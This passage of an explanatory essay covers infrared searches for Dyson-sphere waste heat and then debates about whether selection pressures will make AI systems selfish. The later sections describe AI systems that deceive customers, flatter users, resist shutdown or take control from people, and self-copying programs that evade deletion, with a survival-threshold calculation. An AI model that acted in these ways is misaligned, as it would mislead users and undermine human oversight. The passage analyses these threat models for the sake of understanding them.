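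The largest search in that series used WISE, a space telescope that mapped the sky in infrared. Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III*, surveyed about 100,000 galaxies. They modelled each galaxy as a mixture of old stars and alien waste heat, which exaggerates how much heat could be artificial because real galaxies also contain warm dust. Even so, they found no galaxy that could be turning more than 85% of its starlight into waste heat at the wavelengths they examined. Fifty had enough infrared light to allow more than 50%, but they are probably dusty galaxies forming many stars.

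In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026) searched fewer galaxies in much more detail. They modelled the stars, dust and central black holes of 129 nearby galaxies, using measurements in 24 bands from ultraviolet to infrared. They also added simulated waste heat to the data to test whether their method would detect it. In galaxies that had stopped forming stars, it could detect swarms that captured as little as 4–5% of the starlight. In star-forming spirals, where dust produces a similar glow, the swarms had to capture about 20%. None of the 129 real galaxies showed signs of a swarm.

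A survey that finds no swarms still limits how common they can be. If a fraction *f* of galaxies had detectable swarms, a survey of *N* galaxies would find none with probability (1 − *f*)ᴺ, which falls to 5% when *f* is about 3/*N*. *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (2026) uses the same formula. For 129 galaxies, this 95% confidence limit is 2.3%. Curtis and colleagues also allow for swarms that their method might overlook, and conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 2.6% of galaxies have swarms capturing a quarter of their starlight.

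All these limits concern engineering on an enormous scale. Curtis and colleagues imagine an astronomer in the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small neighbouring galaxy, using their method to look for us. The astronomer would miss a single finished Dyson sphere around the Sun, and would confidently detect humanity only after we had enclosed the equivalent of every star within about 16 to 33 light-years.

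Searches of nearby stars can look for single Dyson spheres. According to *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), astronomers have identified seven small, cool stars with unexpectedly strong infrared light, which partly built spheres could explain. But the extra infrared light alone isn't enough to identify a sphere, because dust or a background galaxy could also produce it.

### Why silence is ambiguous

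Suppose a fraction *p* of galaxies contain a civilisation able to capture a quarter of the galaxy's starlight, and each such civilisation does so with probability *q*. The null result from the survey of 129 galaxies shows only that *p* × *q* is less than 2.6%. This would be true if every galaxy had such a civilisation and one in 40 captured the starlight, or if only one galaxy in 40 had such a civilisation and all of them did. To learn how powerful minds behave, we need *q*, which we can't estimate from the null result without an independent estimate of *p*.

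The result does change some beliefs. A forecaster might start with a 40% chance that no such minds exist nearby, a 30% chance that they exist but use little energy, and a 30% chance that they exist and would light up their galaxies. If the search would certainly have found the last kind, finding none raises the other two chances to 57% and 43%. Their ratio is still 4 to 3, so the result doesn't help the forecaster choose between them.

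Wright and colleagues think that quiet habits are a poor explanation for why we see no sign of aliens, because every group of aliens would need to have them. They call the assumption that all aliens behave alike the "monocultural fallacy". If a galaxy contained 50 groups, each with an independent 10% chance of expanding without restraint, the chance of at least one doing so would be 99.5%. Settlement would also be quick by astronomical standards. Curtis and colleagues estimate that even ships travelling at a hundredth or a thousandth of the speed of light could span a galaxy within about 100 million years. A quiet galaxy would then be good evidence that it had very few alien groups, or none.

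However, the calculation depends on the groups being independent. A good enough reason to stay cool or quiet would influence all of them, and competition might even spread the behaviour. *Slysh haloes* (2026) discusses one possible reason to stay cool. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information falls with temperature, so a civilisation that wanted as much computation as possible from a limited supply of energy should run its computers cold. Its waste heat would appear at submillimetre wavelengths, which are longer than those WISE observed. If building materials were the main constraint instead, the computers would run warmer, and infrared searches would be suitable.

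Both civilisations face scarcity, but an astronomer who doesn't know which resource is scarcer can't tell where to look. A few searches have covered colder possibilities. Curtis and colleagues describe one by the astronomer Brian Lacki, who looked for entire galaxies hidden behind very cold screens and found none among roughly three million. His search would have missed any galaxy whose inhabitants had enclosed only some of its stars.

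### Blind selection and breeding in AI

The argument that complex aliens must have evolved makes an exception for things designed by evolved beings, which include AI. Some researchers still think that competition will shape AI systems much as natural selection shapes living things. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that selection can act on AI systems because they vary, developers build new ones from old ones, and the systems that do well spread. He argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that it may become a dominant force in AI development as competition weakens human safeguards. Selfish systems might then take more control from people, which would weaken the safeguards further. Hendrycks accepts that unprecedented global coordination could stop this.

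*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, uses "selfish" for traits that expand the influence of AI systems at people's expense, whether or not the systems intend any harm. A system is selfish in this sense if it puts many people out of work, or if it helps to build more capable successors that people find harder to understand. Cheap automation would be enough to make part of the prediction come true, so a forecaster could be right that selfish AI will spread and still have little idea whether any of it would resist being turned off.

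The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that meeting the minimal conditions for selection isn't enough to produce selfishness. Dogs vary, inherit traits and differ in how many puppies they leave, but for thousands of years people have chosen which dogs breed, and dogs are now mostly friendly and obedient. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI development resembles this domestication, because people with foresight decide which systems to copy and can choose docile ones. Even fierce competition between companies need not favour selfishness if customers prefer obedient products.

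They accept that the argument would change if AI systems began to reproduce without supervision. Boudry regards selection as a more serious danger than instrumental convergence. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) notes that selection is known to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, and would work as well in computers as in living cells. It adds that arguments from instrumental convergence depend on contested assumptions about how thought and motivation are connected.

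Heylighen reaches a similar conclusion by comparing AI with living things. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, he argues that an organism's values come from its need to keep rebuilding itself. It has to find food, repair damage and get rid of waste, and selection has removed the lineages that did this badly. A language model has no such work to do. If its data centre lost power, the model would stop and people would have to restart it. Because people select AI systems for usefulness, Heylighen expects these systems to be submissive and prone to flattery rather than domineering.

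This explains why a language model needn't have inherited an animal's urge to survive, but it doesn't show that the model will lack one. Heylighen accepts that models absorb human values from text, and gives the example that a model will usually complete "Killing innocent people is ..." in an ethical way. But if assistants take their characters from human writing, as Marks and colleagues suggest, they could pick up ambition, rivalry and fear of death in the same way, even if nobody selected them for survival.

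### Who chooses the survivors

Hendrycks and these critics agree about much of the mechanism. They disagree mainly about who or what will decide which systems get copied.

| Case | How copies arise | Where variation comes from | What decides which copies last | What selection should favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wild birds | Birds breed | Mutation and the mixing of genes | Food, weather and predators | Whatever leaves more descendants |
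| Pet dogs | Owners arrange matings | Mutation and the mixing of genes | Owners' preferences | Friendliness, and anything else that owners reward |
| Commercial AI models | Developers copy them | Deliberate changes and accidents of training | Developers and customers | Usefulness, or the appearance of it |
| Programs that copy themselves without permission | The programs do it | Copying errors and self-modification | Access to computers and success at avoiding deletion | Spreading and hiding |

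Breeding protects people only from traits that the breeder can see and wants to avoid. Suppose a farmer keeps hens in groups and always breeds from the best layer in each group. If some hens lay more because they bully the others away from the food, the farmer will breed bullies without meaning to. Similarly, a company that keeps whichever AI system earns the most money may favour one that deceives customers. A milder case is flattery, where people who reward answers they enjoy will get more pleasant answers, but not necessarily more accurate ones.

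Blind selection of small differences would change commercial models slowly, because all the copies of one model are alike and selection acts mostly between versions. A developer that released four versions a year would produce 20 generations in five years. Over that period, the odds of a trait with a 2% advantage per generation would increase only about 1.5 times, compared with 20,000 times for the birds. But developers can also make large changes on purpose, and Heylighen points out that reinforcement learning is itself a fast form of selection, since it strengthens responses that succeed and weakens those that fail. The reward determines which responses are strengthened, so a badly chosen reward can have large effects within a single version.

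When breeders choose which systems survive, a forecaster has to know what the breeders want and how well they can check for it. This is close to Bostrom's method of predicting a machine's behaviour from its designers' competence, and it requires knowing the breeders' goals instead of the machine's. Programs that copied themselves would be easier to predict in one respect, because those still running after many rounds of copying would be good at spreading and avoiding deletion, whatever their makers had intended.

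Whether such programs could last depends on a threshold like the one at Hanson's frontier. Suppose people find and delete 99% of the copies in every round. If each remaining copy makes 50 new ones and then stops, the population halves each round and soon dies out. If each makes 200, the population doubles each round, and copies that are slightly harder to find make up a growing share of it.
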